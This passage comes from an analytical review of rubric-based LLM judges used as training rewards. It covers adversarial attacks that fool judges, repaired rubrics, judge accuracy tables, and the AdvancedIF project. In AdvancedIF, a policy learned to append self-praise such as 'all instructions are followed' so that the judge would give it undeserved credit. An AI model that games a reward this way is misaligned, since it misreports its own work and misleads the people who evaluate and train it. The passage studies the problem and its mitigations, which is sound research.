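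This is direct evidence that editing criteria can reduce false credit, but more than a third of the attacks still succeeded against the more reliable version. That success rate depends on Mistral's verdicts. When three people labelled 42 high-scoring answers, they rejected 6 of the 22 that Mistral had called exploits and found 3 exploits it had missed. According to an appendix, Mistral could not see the criterion under attack, which would make it hard to tell whether an answer violates that criterion's purpose.

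Roy and colleagues didn't measure the fool rate with a small judge or train a policy on the repaired rubrics. A capable model that had read the criteria produced the attacks, so a policy in training might never find some of them.

### Does the repaired rubric help a smaller judge?

Another repair, meant to match human preferences better, is to drop criteria that often distinguish two answers but don't reliably favour the one people preferred. Length is an example, since people sometimes want a longer answer and sometimes a shorter one. Dropping such criteria raised average accuracy across three judges from 65.0% to 68.6%.

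The paper presents this as a gain over the discovered rubric, but the same judges' results without a rubric are also a relevant baseline. The table gives the judges' accuracy on new pairs, in percent. In some tests, the judge scored each criterion before choosing an answer.

| Judge and method | No rubric | Discovered rubric | After preference repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, direct choice | 67.8 | 65.2 | 68.6 |
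| Kimi K2.5, direct choice | 70.3 | 67.9 | 70.5 |
| Kimi K2.5, criteria first | 70.5 | 66.0 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, direct choice | 66.4 | 63.6 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, criteria first | 68.7 | 63.0 | 67.0 |

(The table leaves out DeepSeek-V3 with criteria first, because without a rubric the model often refused that prompt.)

The discovered rubric made every judge worse, and repairing it mostly returned them to their performance without a rubric. Qwen3-32B, by far the smallest of the three judges, still did slightly worse with the repaired rubric than with none. Roy and colleagues list this as a limitation and leave rubrics for smaller judges to later work.

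The differences are small and the criteria are general, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that small judges benefit from question-specific rubrics. But it is another case where a weaker judge didn't gain more from explicit criteria. Twenty criteria about structure, evidence and terminology give such a judge more to weigh but don't specify the right answer.

### A criterion against self-praise

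Some researchers try to fix a rubric after a policy has learned to exploit it. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, using a judge that checked a list of criteria for each prompt. Early in the project, the policy began adding lines such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the judge gave it undeserved credit.

The team added two criteria to every rubric. One requires a clean answer without strange artefacts such as long self-evaluations, and the other a complete answer with no cut-off final sentence. A judge can check both without specialist knowledge. The policy got a reward of 1 only if it met every criterion, so failing either of these gave it 0. In an ordinary weighted sum with 26 criteria, failing one criterion against self-praise would lower the reward very little.

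The team also improved the judge, another copy of Llama 4 Maverick, in two stages. They first trained it on about 5,000 prompts with expert verdicts and explanations. They then used reinforcement learning on about 14,000 prompts, rewarding it for matching the experts' verdicts. The table shows the judge's average F1 score against human labels on held-out data.

| Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
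| Llama 4 Maverick, before training | 0.515 |
| After supervised training | 0.656 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.728 |
| o3-mini, for comparison | 0.723 |

He and colleagues claim that the two added criteria "fully address" the reward hacking, but their evidence is qualitative. When they removed the criteria, the policy again tended to write overlong answers or add misleading artefacts, and its answers were less coherent than with the criteria. They also observed that policies exploited the untrained judge more than the trained one. They give examples of these observations, but no rates of self-praise with and without the criteria.

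The claim is plausible for this trick, because it is easy to recognise and the all-or-nothing reward penalises it heavily. But neither criterion addresses topic matching or partial credit. Those errors depend on how well the judge applies the other criteria, and agreement of 0.728 is low enough to allow many of them.

Training raised the policy's score on two benchmarks graded by a language model, from 51.4% to 58.1% on the team's own benchmark and from 37.4% to 40.3% on MultiChallenge, another test of instruction following. On IFEval, where a program checks whether responses follow the instructions, the score rose only from 89.9% to 90.0%. This isn't evidence of hacking, because IFEval was already close to its ceiling, but it leaves the main gains unconfirmed by a test that is immune to gaming.

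### What narrower criteria cost

More criteria cost more to check. If the judge grades each one separately, going from 7.4 to 20 criteria means 2.7 times as many requests. Putting the whole list in one request is cheaper but somewhat less accurate on the contested criteria. A developer could also keep the shorter rubric and spend the money saved on a better judge, but none of these studies compared the two options at the same cost.

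With PReMISE, attacking 20 criteria 500 times each takes 10,000 attacks, plus scoring and verification. That is a lot of computation for one question's rubric, but reasonable for a rubric that a developer will use on thousands of prompts.

A less obvious drawback of splitting compound criteria is that a wrong answer can earn partial credit even when the judge gets every verdict right. In an example from He and colleagues, a user wants a list of hikes with each trail's name bold, italicized and underlined. The answer uses only bold, and the expert marks the criterion as unmet. A lenient judge might give it full credit. With three separate criteria, even that judge would probably get each verdict right, but a weighted sum would give the answer a third of the credit for something the user would consider wrong.

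An all-or-nothing reward prevents this, but it makes long rubrics more sensitive to judge errors. Suppose a judge wrongly denies credit for each met criterion with an independent 5% probability. A perfect answer then gets the reward about 70% of the time with 7 criteria, but only 36% of the time with 20. The model also learns nothing from a group of answers that all miss at least one criterion.

He et al. still got their best result with this reward, at 58.1%, compared with 53.6% when the policy earned a share of the reward for each criterion it met. The paper reports 55.7% for a mixture of the two, but the three category scores behind that figure average 52.8%. The benchmark requires an answer to meet every criterion, so it favours a policy trained on the same rule.

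Narrowing also doesn't make every criterion easier to check. The hiking rubric requires hikes to be listed from shortest to longest, the kind of clear criterion that GPT-4o often misjudged in the tests by Pan and colleagues. PReMISE's cap for false claims is harder still, because the judge has to know which claims are false. Some narrow criteria don't need a judge at all. For example, a program can check the 100-word limit that disappeared from the email rubric.
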